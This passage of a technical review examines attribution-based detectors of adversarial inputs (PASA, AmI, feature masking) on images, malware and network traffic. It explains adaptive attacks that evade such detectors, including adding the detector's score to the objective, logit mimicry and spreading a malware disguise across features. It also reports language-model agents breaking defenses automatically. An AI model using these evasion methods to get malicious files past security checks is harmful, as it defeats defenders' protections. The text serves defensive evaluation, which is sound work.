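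It is also unclear when PASA rejects an input. Bhusal and colleagues write in one place that it does so if either number fails its threshold, and in another that both must fail. If each threshold alone wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs, the first rule would wrongly flag between 1% and 2% of them, and the second at most 1%.

PASA cannot work on a linear model. In the toy malware scorer, noise of a given size changes the score by the same amount for every file, so the padded malware and the harmless program would react identically. The same is true of Drebin's model. Its features are also either present or absent, so adding 0.1 to one of them is meaningless. PASA doesn't suit EMBER's baseline model either, because integrated gradients doesn't work on decision trees. The remaining candidates are neural networks with numerical features, which include some intrusion detectors.

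### How closely attributions follow the output

If the attributions only ever moved when the output did, computing them would be a waste of time. Bhusal and colleagues examine the connection in a single-layer network, which computes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through a smooth function $H$:

$$F(x) = H(\langle w, x \rangle).$$

Let $v = u + \alpha(x-u)$ be a point on the straight path from the baseline to the input. The gradient for feature $i$ at that point, and the rate at which the output changes along the path, are

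$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial v_i} = w_i\,H'(\langle w, v\rangle), \qquad \frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \langle w, x-u\rangle\,H'(\langle w, v\rangle).$$

Both contain the same factor $H'$. Replacing it in the first expression with its value from the second, and integrating over the path, gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,u) = \bigl[F(x)-F(u)\bigr]\,\frac{w_i(x_i-u_i)}{\langle w, x-u\rangle}.$$

Each feature therefore gets credit for the output in proportion to its contribution to the weighted sum. To find out what noise does, Bhusal and colleagues approximate the change in attributions by the integrated gradients of the noisy copy, with the original input as the baseline. Writing $\Delta$ for the noise, this gives

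$$\delta_2 \approx \bigl|F(x')-F(x)\bigr|\;\frac{\sum_i |w_i\Delta_i|}{\bigl|\sum_i w_i\Delta_i\bigr|}.$$

They conclude that $\delta_2$ is proportional to the change in output. This is not quite right, because the fraction multiplying that change varies with the noise. The fraction depends only on the noise and the weights, so if the formula were exact, the attribution change would be the output change multiplied by a random number. Measuring the attribution change would then add no information to a detector that already measured the output.

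But the approximation fails when the output has levelled off. For example, suppose a model adds two features and caps the sum at 1. With a baseline of zero, the input (1, 1) gets an output of 1 and attributions of (0.5, 0.5). If noise changes the input to (1.5, 1), the output is still 1, but the attributions become (0.6, 0.4). The approximate formula gives zero for $\delta_2$, but the true value is 0.2.

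Completeness leads to a more general result. The attributions sum to $F(x) - F(u)$, so for any network

$$\delta_2 \ge \bigl|F(x')-F(x)\bigr|,$$

where $F$ is the logit of the class that the attributions explain. In the earlier example, that logit fell by 0.4 and the attributions moved by 0.8. A large change in output always means a large change in attributions, but the attributions can also move by themselves. Only an experiment can show whether this extra movement helps to tell attacked inputs from clean ones.

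### What the attributions add

Bhusal and colleagues ran PASA with each measurement alone and with both together. The table gives some of the AUCs for attacks that could change each pixel by up to 32/255 of its range. VGG and ResNet are image classifier designs, and ResNet is usually deeper.

| Data and network | Attack | Output only | Attributions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
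| CIFAR-10, VGG | PGD | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGD | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | PGD | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | FGSM | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | PGD | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.98 |

The attributions add nothing in the first two rows but account for the entire result in the third. Combining the two measurements clearly helps only on CIFAR-100 and against PGD on ImageNet.

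An AUC of 0.13, far below 0.5, means that most attacked images fell on the side of the scale that the detector treats as clean. Flagging the opposite side would have raised the AUC to 0.87. But on the same network, the attributions scored 0.87 against FGSM without any reversal. The two attacks pushed the reaction in opposite directions, so a detector that used only the attributions and flagged one side would not have caught both.

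The combined score of 0.98 is therefore surprising, and the paper doesn't explain how it merges the two measurements into the single number that an AUC requires. The attributions clearly contain useful information on some networks, but it is less clear how a defender who doesn't know the attack would extract it. There is no such comparison for network traffic, so these experiments don't show whether an intrusion detector needs the attributions or only the logits.

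### Results on images

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, PASA had an average AUC of 0.93 over all the attacks. The next best detector was MagNet, which tries to rebuild each image with an autoencoder, at 0.79. On MNIST, MagNet did better than PASA, with 0.94 against 0.83.

Detection rates at strict thresholds vary much more. At a 1% false positive rate, PASA caught 82% of C&W images on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, 6.8% on the CIFAR-10 VGG network and 2.1% on MNIST, which is close to the 1% that random flagging would catch. Bhusal and colleagues blame the low resolution of MNIST images, which gives integrated gradients fewer pixels to distribute scores over.

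PASA is also poor at detecting small changes, which may be all an attacker needs. Against a version of PGD that limits the total change to an image (measured by Euclidean, or L2, distance), its AUC on the CIFAR-10 ResNet was 0.59, although the other detectors did worse. These images differed from the originals by an average of 0.25 on the paper's measure of distortion, compared with 8.5 for ordinary PGD at the same nominal strength, whose larger changes PASA detects better.

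### Results on network traffic

For the security test, Bhusal and colleagues used a version of CIC-IDS2017 in which other researchers had fixed errors in the features and labels. They merged all attack types into one malicious class and trained a small neural network with two hidden layers. For comparison, they ran U-LOO, a version of ML-LOO that needs no attack examples. It keeps Yang and colleagues' interquartile range but computes attributions with integrated gradients instead of leave-one-out.

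| Attack | PASA, AUC | U-LOO, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| PGD | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| BIM (similar to PGD, but without a random start) | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| C&W | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Auto-PGD (PGD with automatic settings) | 0.97 | 0.63 |

These are PASA's most consistent results but also the hardest to interpret. Bhusal and colleagues altered the feature vectors directly and acknowledge that real traffic might not be able to produce the altered vectors. The vectors may not even be valid, because categories are encoded as separate features that are either 0 or 1, and FGSM shifts every feature it can by a small amount. Unless something rounds the values back, and the paper mentions no such step, the altered flow belongs partly to one category and partly to another. A one-line check that these features are 0 or 1 would then detect the altered flow without any attributions.

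The noise is also tiny. The features lie between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.0005, and PASA in effect measures how steep the model is right around the flow. A gradient-based attack may well leave a flow where the model is unusually steep or flat, but an unfamiliar genuine flow might also lie in such a spot.

The traffic results include only AUCs, not detection rates at a low false positive rate. The classifier's accuracy is 99.04% in the text but 80.18% in a table. At the lower figure, it would misclassify about one flow in five, and few companies would want to protect such a model.

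Bhusal and colleagues left MagNet out of this comparison because it was designed for images. But autoencoders also work on traffic, as Sharma and colleagues' detector shows, and one trained on the raw features would have been a stronger baseline than U-LOO.

### An attacker who knows about PASA

Bhusal and colleagues also attacked their own detector, which many developers of such methods don't do. They modified PGD to attack the CIFAR-10 ResNet, with a maximum change of 0.1 per pixel. They added one or both of two penalties to the usual objective of fooling the classifier. The first penalized the distance between the altered image's attributions and the original's, and the second did the same for the logits. They generated 1,000 images for each version of the attack.

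| What the attack tries to match | Images that fooled the classifier | PASA's AUC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary PGD) | 100% | 0.98 | 0.065 |
| Attributions | 100% | 0.75 | 26.21 |
| Logits | 100% | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Both | 100% | 0.69 | 28.33 |

The combined attack changed the images about as much as ordinary PGD did, with an average distance from the originals of 2.7 compared with 2.6.

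Bhusal and colleagues consider 0.69 competitive against such a strong attacker. The combined attack took more than 400 times as long as ordinary PGD. In the attack on attributions alone, the important regions of the altered and original images overlapped by only 43% on average. The researchers argue that the attacker's two goals conflict, because the image must stay misclassified while its explanation resembles the one for the correct label.

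There is a theorem in their favor. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, consider a clean image $x$ of class $y$ and an altered version $x'$ that the model assigns to class $y'$. They compare the attributions of the two images for both classes and average the two L1 differences. If the attribution method satisfies completeness, then

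$$D(x,x') \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\bigr),$$

where $f_y$ is the logit of class $y$. The proof takes two steps. An L1 difference between two lists is at least the difference between their sums, and completeness turns those sums into logits. To change the verdict, the attack then has to close the gap between the two logits, and this movement must appear in the attributions. If the clean image has logits of 8 and 2, for example, $D$ is at least 3 however cleverly the attacker works.

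But $D$ compares the altered image with the clean original, which the defender doesn't have. PASA compares the altered image with its own noisy copy, and the theorem puts no limit on that difference. Boopathy and colleagues also found that attackers can reduce the difference between the clean and altered images' attributions much more easily if the defender looks at only one class.

For the same reason, the attack on PASA was harder than it needed to be. The altered image only has to react to noise by a normal amount; it doesn't have to reproduce the original's attributions or logits. Bhusal and colleagues did not optimize for a normal reaction directly, so the AUC of 0.69 was measured under an indirect attack, and a direct one could well lower it further.

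The argument that the attack is too slow is also weaker than it looks. Matching only the logits took a third of a second per image and still lowered the AUC to 0.76. The full attack took 28 seconds per image on a single, fairly old graphics card, and someone trying to get one piece of malware past a scanner can easily wait that long. Even 1,000 images would take only about eight hours.

Bhusal and colleagues give no detection rates for this test, so it is hard to say how many attacks a detector with an AUC of 0.69 would stop. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second network to check an image classifier's answers, attacked both together, and set the threshold to flag about 5% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, an attack that left the detector with an AUC of 0.79 got past it 57% of the time, and one that left it with 0.65 got past it 96% of the time. On a dataset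 of house numbers, an attack that left it with 0.72 got past it 95% of the time. PASA's ROC curve may have a different shape, but 0.69 could mean almost no protection at a usable false alarm rate.

They also attacked four simpler detectors by targeting each one's suspicion score. On CIFAR-10, all four detectors' AUCs fell to about 0.03 or less, so altered images almost always scored as less suspicious than clean ones. PASA hasn't been tested this way.

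A newer detector has been tested against attacks designed to evade it, and it did badly. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, also fit their detector on clean data only. Part of it transforms the image and measures how much the output changes compared with the network's inner layers. Its AUC on ordinary attacks was mostly above 0.95. When the attack also targeted the detector's score, 77% to 79% of attempts fooled the classifier and got past the detector, at a false positive rate of 5%. This detector doesn't use attributions, but the result shows that a detector with a high AUC on ordinary attacks can still fail against attacks designed to evade it.

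None of these attacks involved network traffic, so nobody knows how they would affect PASA's AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on CIC-IDS2017. Real traffic limits what an attacker can change, which should help the defender. But the intrusion classifier is a much smaller network than the image classifier, so each step of the attack would take less computation.

### Masking the most important features

Noise disturbs all the features at once. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, instead use the attributions to choose what to disturb:

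1. Compute integrated gradients for the predicted class and keep the features with positive scores, which are those that support the verdict.
2. Sort them from highest to lowest.
3. Set a small share from the top of the list to the baseline value, such as black for a pixel, and run the model again.
4. If the verdict stays the same, mask a larger share and repeat.
5. Record the share at which the verdict changes. If it is unusually small, the input is suspicious.

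In the toy malware scorer, the padded malware scores −1.0. With an all-zero baseline, its 700 strings contribute −3.5 and are the only evidence for the benign verdict. Masking them raises the score to 2.5, so the scorer classifies the file as malicious again. Since malware attackers mostly add things to a file, masking the evidence for a benign verdict may undo the attacker's changes. Masking also suits features that are either present or absent, for which Gaussian noise makes no sense.

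The toy scorer also shows the test's weaknesses. A legitimate installer that is packed, unsigned and full of text could have 400 strings and no injection call. It would also score −1.0, and masking the strings would raise the score to 1.0, so the test would flag it. If an attacker spread the disguise over ten features that contribute −0.35 each, masking one would raise the score only to −0.65, which is still benign. The defender would have to mask three features to change the verdict, and a test that masked that many would flag more legitimate software.

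Jha and colleagues tested only images, and false alarms were a serious problem there too. On MNIST, masking the top 20% changed the label of 53% to 72% of the attacked images, depending on the attack, but also of 19% of the clean ones. On ImageNet, masking the top 0.4% changed the label of 71% to 97% of the attacked images and 33% of the clean ones, a false alarm rate far too high for a malware scanner.

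The method worked best on adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that an attacker can print and place in a scene. Masking the highest-scoring 0.4% of pixels changed the label of at least 98% of the images in which a patch had fooled the classifier. Most of the high scores were inside the patch, so the mask removed the attack. The closest equivalent in malware would be a disguise made of one large block of padding.

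For the other attacks, the explanation is less certain. Jha et al. believe that altered images depend on a few high-scoring pixels, but Yang et al. and Bhusal et al. found that attacks scatter the scores more widely. On ImageNet, labels changed most often for C&W (97%) and DeepFool (95%), which both search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Their images probably lie just across the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance could change the label back. Masking the same number of random pixels would show how much the attributions contribute, but Jha et al. don't report such a test.

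They also didn't attack the masking procedure itself. *SpaNN* (2025), a later patch detector that applies a range of thresholds to a map of important regions, was tested against an attacker who knew about the detector. Making the patch stealthier reduced its ability to fool the model faster than it reduced the detector's ability to find it. This is encouraging for patches, where the attack has to be strong in one place, but malware authors can usually spread their changes more widely.

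## Attackers who know the detector

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that optimize against the classifier alone. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense. When Bhusal and colleagues tried one on PASA, the detector's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.69.

Testing a detector against ordinary attacks is somewhat useful, because a detector that misses those will miss better ones too. But a good result applies only to the inputs that a few attack programs produce. Carlini and Wagner (2017) give an example in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. An earlier detector rewrote each image as a mix of standard patterns, and altered MNIST digits used the rarest patterns far more than clean ones did. Those patterns consisted mostly of border pixels, which are almost always blank in MNIST but which the attack software had changed slightly. An attacker who knew this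 could leave the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, where borders contain real content, the difference disappeared even though no one had tried to hide it.

### Adding the detector to the objective

Suppose an attacker starts with an input $x$ and can turn it into any version $x'$ in a set $A(x)$, such as all the versions of a program that still work. Let $\ell(x')$ be a loss that is zero or less when the classifier gives the verdict the attacker wants. Let $s(x')$ be the detector's suspicion score and $\tau$ its alarm threshold. The attacker wants to fool the classifier, stay below the threshold and change little:

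$$\min_{x' \in A(x)} \; d(x,x') + c\,\bigl[\max(\ell(x'),0) + \lambda \max(s(x')-\tau,\,0)\bigr].$$

Here $d$ measures the size of the change, and $c$ and $\lambda$ set the weight of each goal. An ordinary attack leaves out the term with $s$. Once both terms in the brackets are zero, the input passes the classifier and the detector, and the only remaining goal is to make the change smaller. A malware author may drop $d$ if the size of the change doesn't matter to them.

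An attacker can include attributions in this objective like any other quantity. A leave-one-out score is the difference between two model outputs, so its gradient is the difference between two gradients. Integrated gradients contains gradients, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which is slower but possible. A SHAP value is a weighted sum of model outputs, so it also has a gradient if the model is a neural network and the defender always samples the same combinations of features, although Fidel and colleagues expected SHAP to be an obstacle because they considered its computation non-differentiable.

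Some detectors contain a step that has no gradient, such as a decision tree. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways around this. The attacker can replace the step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or estimate the gradient by running the system on many slightly different inputs.

### Spreading out the disguise

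An attacker can evade a detector for the toy malware scorer without using gradients. The padded malware had one SHAP value of −3.0, from its 700 strings. Suppose the detector flags any file with a SHAP value below −2, and the scorer has six more features that occur in only a few programs, nearly all of them legitimate. Each of these features lowers the score by 0.5, and their average values are about zero. The attacker can go back to 100 strings and add the six features instead.

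| Version of the malware | Most negative SHAP value | Sum of absolute SHAP values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 strings | −3.0 | 6.35 | −1.0 |
| 100 strings, six added features | −0.5 | 6.35 | −1.0 |
| 100 strings, four added features | −0.5 | 5.35 | 0.0 |

Six values of −0.5 have replaced the one of −3.0, and the file no longer triggers the alarm.

The defender could switch to the sum of absolute values, which hasn't changed. The attacker cannot remove the evidence of malice and has to cancel it, so spreading the cancellation out doesn't reduce the sum. But the attacker can reduce it by cancelling no more than necessary. Four features bring the score to exactly 0, which the scorer counts as benign, and the sum falls to 5.35.

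A threshold below 5.35 would still catch that version, but it would also catch some legitimate software, because the attacker has moved the malware's absolute sum into the range of legitimate programs. One example is a signed game with copy protection that is packed, contains the injection call and has 500 strings. Its SHAP values are 1.6, 1.35, −0.6 and −2.0, so its absolute sum is 5.55, and any threshold on this statistic that flags the malware also flags the game.

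### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. None of the ten used attributions, but their designs resemble those of detectors that do. Some train a second network, some compare an input's statistics with those of clean data, and one adds randomness and checks the output.

The study considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first does not know the detector exists, the second knows its design but has to train a substitute on other data, and the third has a full copy of the detector.

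To attack a classifier and a second network together, Carlini and Wagner treated "altered" as one more class. If the classifier has $N$ classes with logits $Z_F$, and the detector's logit $Z_D$ is positive when it flags an image, the extra class gets the logit

$$G_{N+1}(x) = (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j.$$

As long as the classifier's largest logit is positive, the extra class wins exactly when the detector would flag the image. An attack that targets an ordinary class of the combined model therefore has to fool both networks. The table shows results for four of the detectors. Its last column gives the average Euclidean distance between the altered images and the originals, first for a classifier without the detector and then with it.

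| Detector | C&W images caught when the attacker ignores the detector | Average change needed, without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "altered" class (MNIST) | 98.5% | 2.05, 2.26 |
| Separate network that takes the image (MNIST) | 98% | 2.05, 2.31 |
| Separate network that takes inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169, 0.227 |
| Uncertainty when random neurons are switched off (MNIST) | 75% | 2.05, 3.68 |

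The adaptive attack succeeded every time against the first two detectors and 98% of the time against the last. The attacker had to change digits only about a tenth more to evade a detector that had caught 98% of altered digits. The designs that used a second network were the least effective of the ten. This result is discouraging for detectors that train a second network on SHAP values, although attributions might in principle be harder to control than pixels or inner layers.

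The attack remained effective even when the attacker had no copy of the defense. For the first detector in the table, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker and the defender separate halves of the training data and built the attack on the attacker's own model. It fooled the defender's model 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same kind of attack needed against an undefended model.

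The detector that switches off random neurons was the hardest to evade. The first adaptive attack used the same combined function as before, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. A defender who tested only that attack could have reported that the detector was fairly robust. The attack struggled because the uncertainty measure came from probabilities, which vary by several orders of magnitude, so the optimization couldn't balance it against the other terms. Carlini and Wagner then looked for images that fooled many copies of the network at once, each with random neurons switched off. An image that fools all the copies also has low uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, this required changes about five times as large as for an undefended network, but people still couldn't see them.

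Detectors that measure two or more quantities often look safe because an attack that adds its goals into one sum can keep pushing hard on a goal it has already met, at the expense of the other. The attack in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski et al., 2021) instead targets either the classifier or the detector at each step, and removes the part of the step that would undo progress on the other. It reduced four leading detectors to 0% accuracy, and none of the altered images were detected.

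### Copying normal behavior

PASA's first measurement is how much the logits change when noise is added, and researchers have already directly attacked another test that uses noise. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed checking whether noise moves an image's logits toward a different class, because noise tends to move the logits of an ordinary adversarial image back toward the true class. The paper reported detecting 99% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images at a 1% false positive rate.

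They also suggested that an attacker who knew about the test would make the altered image fool the classifier under noise as well. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, found that this attack was poorly suited to evading the test. In one setting, the test caught 99.9% of ordinary C&W images at a 5% false positive rate and still caught 49% of those optimized under noise. Those images reliably fooled the classifier, but their logits were still unusual.

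In the successful attack, logit mimicry, the attacker first computes the average logits of clean images in each class, with and without noise. To make an image pass as a cat, the attacker then alters it so that its logits match the cat averages in both conditions. The test caught at most 2.2% of these images at the same 5% false positive rate, so it flagged clean images more often than altered ones.

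Hosseini and colleagues tried training the detector on mimicry images. They trained a small neural network on the logits of clean and mimicry images, and it caught 63% of new mimicry images. When they added this network's output to the attack objective, detection fell to 1.7%. They then ran 25 rounds in which they generated 1,000 new images that evaded the current detector and trained the detector to recognize them. The final detector caught 83% of plain mimicry images but only 2.9% of images made to evade it, still at a 5% false positive rate.

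Each round trained the detector on the previous attack but left room for another. A longer or better training process might do more. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes such a process, set up as a game in which the attacker maximizes the loss that the defender minimizes. But there is a theoretical reason to expect limited gains.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector implies a robust classifier. Suppose a system $g$ either labels an input or rejects it. For any clean input $x$ with label $y$, it returns $y$, and for any $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, it returns $y$ or rejects. One can build a classifier from $g$ that never rejects anything:

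1. Given an input $z$, search all points within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that $g$ does not reject.
2. Return the label that $g$ gives to that point.

If an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $z$, the search always finds something, because $x$ itself is within range. Whatever point $u$ it finds satisfies

$$d(x,u) \le d(x,z) + d(z,u) \le \varepsilon,$$

so $g$ must have labeled it correctly. The new classifier is therefore robust up to $\varepsilon/2$. The search would take far too long to run, but the result is a useful check on published claims. For 12 of 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, the claimed detection rates implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had managed to build. It is more likely that the tests were too weak.

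The proof works for any distance measure, including the number of features an attacker adds to a file. A good detector may still be possible, but the proof implies that anyone who claims to have one is also claiming a large advance in robust classification, and needs evidence to match.

### Defenses that had already tried adaptive attacks

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with some adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences, five of which were detectors or included one, and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen substantially below what had been claimed. They used well-known tools. The original tests had not exposed these weaknesses, mostly because their attacks optimized poorly chosen objectives.

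One detector, from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (2019), checked that an image's classification was stable under random noise and that an attack could change it within a few steps. An image classified with unusually high confidence would pass the first check but fail the second. The paper's adaptive attack combined four losses without a way to balance them. Tramèr and colleagues used a much simpler attack, which started with a confidently misclassified image and moved it back toward the original, searching for a point that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, this reduced both the classifier's accuracy and the detector's detection rate to 0%.

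This finding also helps explain the mixed results for noise and masking. PGD tends to produce images with unusually high confidence, and C&W tends to produce images unusually close to the boundary between classes. Stability tests can detect both kinds. An attacker who wants to evade these tests aims for the confidence and stability of an average clean image.

One defense that partly withstood attack used a separate detector for each class, trained against altered images from the start. The original adaptive attack raised the scores of every wrong class's detector, although the attacker needed to fool only one. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time. At a 5% false positive rate, this reduced the system's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. More steps and more random starts lowered accuracy by only one further percentage point, so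 they thought these figures were close to the system's true accuracy under attack. The second version still did worse than ordinary training on altered images without a detector.

Language-model agents can now design some attacks on defenses automatically. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that no automated tool could test a defense properly, because each defense needed an attack designed by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the papers and code of 51 real defense implementations and asked them to produce images that broke the defenses. The best agent in the first version succeeded on 21%. In the later conference version, a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of a set of simplified defenses written as exercises. These figures are for models from 2025 and are best read as a minimum. A defender can no longer assume that only a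 few specialists could design an attack against an obscure detector.

### The dispute over AmI

AmI, the face-recognition detector that strengthens neurons associated with facial features, is the most disputed case involving explanations. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a network recognizes a normal photo from features that people can name, such as the eyes and nose. Since an altered photo has almost the same eyes and nose, they inferred that the wrong answer must come from something else in the network.

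To find the neurons for the nose, they pasted other people's noses into a photo and noted which neurons changed more than the median for their layer. They also pasted the original nose into other photos and noted which neurons changed no more than the median. Neurons that met both conditions were "witnesses" for the nose. They then built a copy of the network that strengthened the witnesses and weakened the other neurons. AmI flags a photo if the original network and the copy identify it as different people.

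AmI caught an average of 94% of altered photos across seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 9.91% of clean ones. Tao and colleagues tested only attacks on the original network and did not consider an attacker who knew about the second copy.

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) found that AmI is not robust. Carlini's attack chose a wrong identity at random and altered the photo until the original network was confident in that identity. If the second copy disagreed, he started again, repeating this until the two agreed. This took a median of 25 attempts and eventually succeeded for every photo, so he reported a detection rate of 0%.

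That number describes only the photos left after selection. If every attempt had the same chance of passing, a median of 25 attempts would imply a chance of about 3%, so AmI would still have caught about 97% of individual attempts. That agrees with Tao and colleagues' results for C&W images. Carlini described the attack as oblivious to the defense. He did make each photo without using AmI, but he used AmI's output to decide when to stop.

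Whether this counts as a break depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker with a copy of the detector can make 25 attempts in private and submit only the last, while one who has to test each photo on a live system would typically raise about two dozen alarms first. Tao and colleagues did not state which attacker they assumed or how large a change they allowed. Carlini asked them for the limit, which was about a third of what most other work used.

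Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, 2023) replied that Carlini had used a poor setting. AmI strengthens the witnesses more when a parameter called β is smaller. Tao and colleagues gave β's value as 60, chosen with 100 clean photos. To match the published detection rates, Ma and colleagues needed values between 8 and 19, depending on the attack. They then ran Carlini's code and found that the four photos that passed AmI at 60 no longer passed at 5, which they described as a detection rate of 100%.

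That claim means little, because the later counts from Ma and Ye show that at 5, AmI flagged nearly every attack photo, whether or not the photo had fooled the original network.

Another problem with comparing the settings is that photos fooled the original network far more often in the run at 5 than in the run at 60. Ma and Ye counted 6,705 photos at 5, of which 1,320 (20%) fooled it, and 4,264 at 60, of which only 13 (0.3%) did. β can't explain this difference because it affects only the second copy. Ma and Ye also report that AmI's results depend on the operating system and the software framework, but they list only four to six photos for each combination.

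Ma and Ye complain that AmI's test set contained only altered photos, which is true of the photos used to measure detection rates. But Tao and colleagues measured false positives separately, and got a similar rate of 8.97% on 1,000 photos from another collection.

Carlini has the stronger argument, though he showed less than his 0% result suggests. An attacker who can retry in private will get past AmI at its published setting. The replies don't give good reason to trust AmI, because the setting that blocks Carlini's photos is unusable and a defender can't tune β to an attack before seeing it. Nobody in the exchange optimized a photo against both copies of the network together. Carlini expected this to work in far fewer attempts, and the 2017 results make that likely.

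### What changes with files and traffic

All these experiments used images or sound, where an attacker can change any input value slightly. Malware authors have fewer options because they have to keep their programs working, can only add or remove many features, and may not have access to the model.

There is good evidence that working programs can evade ordinary classifiers. Pierazzi and colleagues used about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018 and evaded both a leading malware classifier and a version hardened against attack, within the constraints they had set to keep changes realistic. The experiment shows that the need to keep an app working doesn't protect a classifier. But neither classifier was paired with an explanation-based detector, so the experiment doesn't show how much harder one would make the attack. Such work is scarce. Of the more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine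 learning that Pierazzi and colleagues counted over six years, only about 40 focused on malware, and many of those altered only feature vectors.

When features are either present or absent, an attacker can't change them by small amounts and has to choose which ones to add. Attributions can help with that choice. According to *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), Rosenberg and colleagues used explanations to find the features that mattered most to a malware classifier, so that an attack could change those first. A security product that shows customers the reasons for each verdict may be giving attackers the same information.

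The same paper describes a worst case in which an attacker manipulates both the verdict and the explanation. It cites work by Dombrowski and colleagues, who altered inputs so that their explanations changed arbitrarily while the model's output stayed about the same. That result requires fine control over the input, which is possible with an image but not with a list of permissions. Discrete features may therefore offer some protection against precise forgery of an explanation. But an attacker only needs an explanation that falls within the wide range seen in normal software.

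The attacker's need to keep the program working helps the defender more. In the toy scorer, the evidence of malice stayed in the list whatever the attacker added. This is guaranteed only when each feature contributes separately, as in a linear model. Suppose a model calls a file malicious if it is packed and has no publisher name. Adding a name changes the verdict to benign. Leave-one-out then gives "packed" a score of zero, because the file would be benign whether or not it was packed. SHAP, with unknown features set to 0, gives 0.5 to "packed" and −0.5 to the name, so it still shows the conflict at half strength. A defender who relies on leftover evidence of malice should check that the attribution method preserves it when features interact.

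An attacker often controls only part of a network flow. Malware that contacts an ordinary website can pad its own requests but can't choose the size of the replies, while a botnet operator who also runs the server can change both. The limits on an attacker depend on the kind of attack, so a test should not apply one set of limits to a whole dataset.

Of the limits on an attacker, defenders are most likely to overestimate lack of access. Carlini and Wagner evaded several detectors using a substitute trained on separate data. To evade one that measured how close an image's inner representation was to those of the training images, the attacker needed only 5% of the training data. Images built on a substitute passed the randomized detector 90% of the time, and 98% after a further 15% increase in the size of the changes. These attackers had similar data and knew the design, while malware authors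 might lack both advantages. But many security products run on the customer's own computer, so an attacker can buy a copy and test files in private.

If the detector ran only on the vendor's servers, attackers would have to experiment where the defender can see them. This could help against an attack like Carlini's on AmI, which needs many failed attempts before one succeeds. But it helps only if someone notices that the attempts are related, for example by spotting 25 slightly different versions of one file, and attackers can hide the connection by using several accounts.

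The limits make attacks harder, sometimes considerably, but there is no good evidence that they stop them. Neither Bhusal and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues tested altered traffic optimized against their detectors, so their high detection rates don't show whether such an attack would succeed.

### What a convincing test contains

A test should first state who the attacker is, including what they know, which changes they can make and how many attempts they can make before someone notices. Hosseini and colleagues follow the old cryptographic rule that a system should be safe even if the enemy knows how it works. For a detector, this means assuming that the attacker knows the attribution method, the baseline and how the defender set the threshold. A test can also include an attacker who knows less, if the defender can explain what keeps the rest secret. A supplier who can manipulate the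 model itself needs a separate test.

The attack should target every part of the system that affects the verdict: the classifier, the attributions and whatever evaluates the attributions. Against PASA, it would optimize directly for a normal reaction to noise. Against an ensemble of explanation methods, it would target all of them together, even if earlier attempts ran out of memory.

When an attack fails, the defender has to find out why. Tramèr and colleagues suggest several checks:

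- An attack that targets the defense should do clearly better than one that ignores it. If the two perform about the same, the adaptive attack is probably badly designed.
- With no limit on the size of the change, the attack should always succeed.
- A higher value of the attack's objective should always mean a more successful attack. Some published objectives could improve without fooling anything.
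- More steps and more random starts should make little difference by the end.

AI agents can now do a first round of this work cheaply, but an agent's failure to beat a detector is weak evidence that the detector is safe.

The results should include the detection rate at a low false positive rate under both the ordinary and adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting it at a false positive rate of 1%. Many malware scanners need a rate of 0.1% or less, which takes many clean files to measure because 0.1% of 1,000 files is only one false alarm. The clean set should also include the legitimate programs that are hardest to tell from disguised malware, such as packed installers and copy-protected games. Otherwise, the defender can choose a threshold that performs very well in the test but fails soon after deployment.

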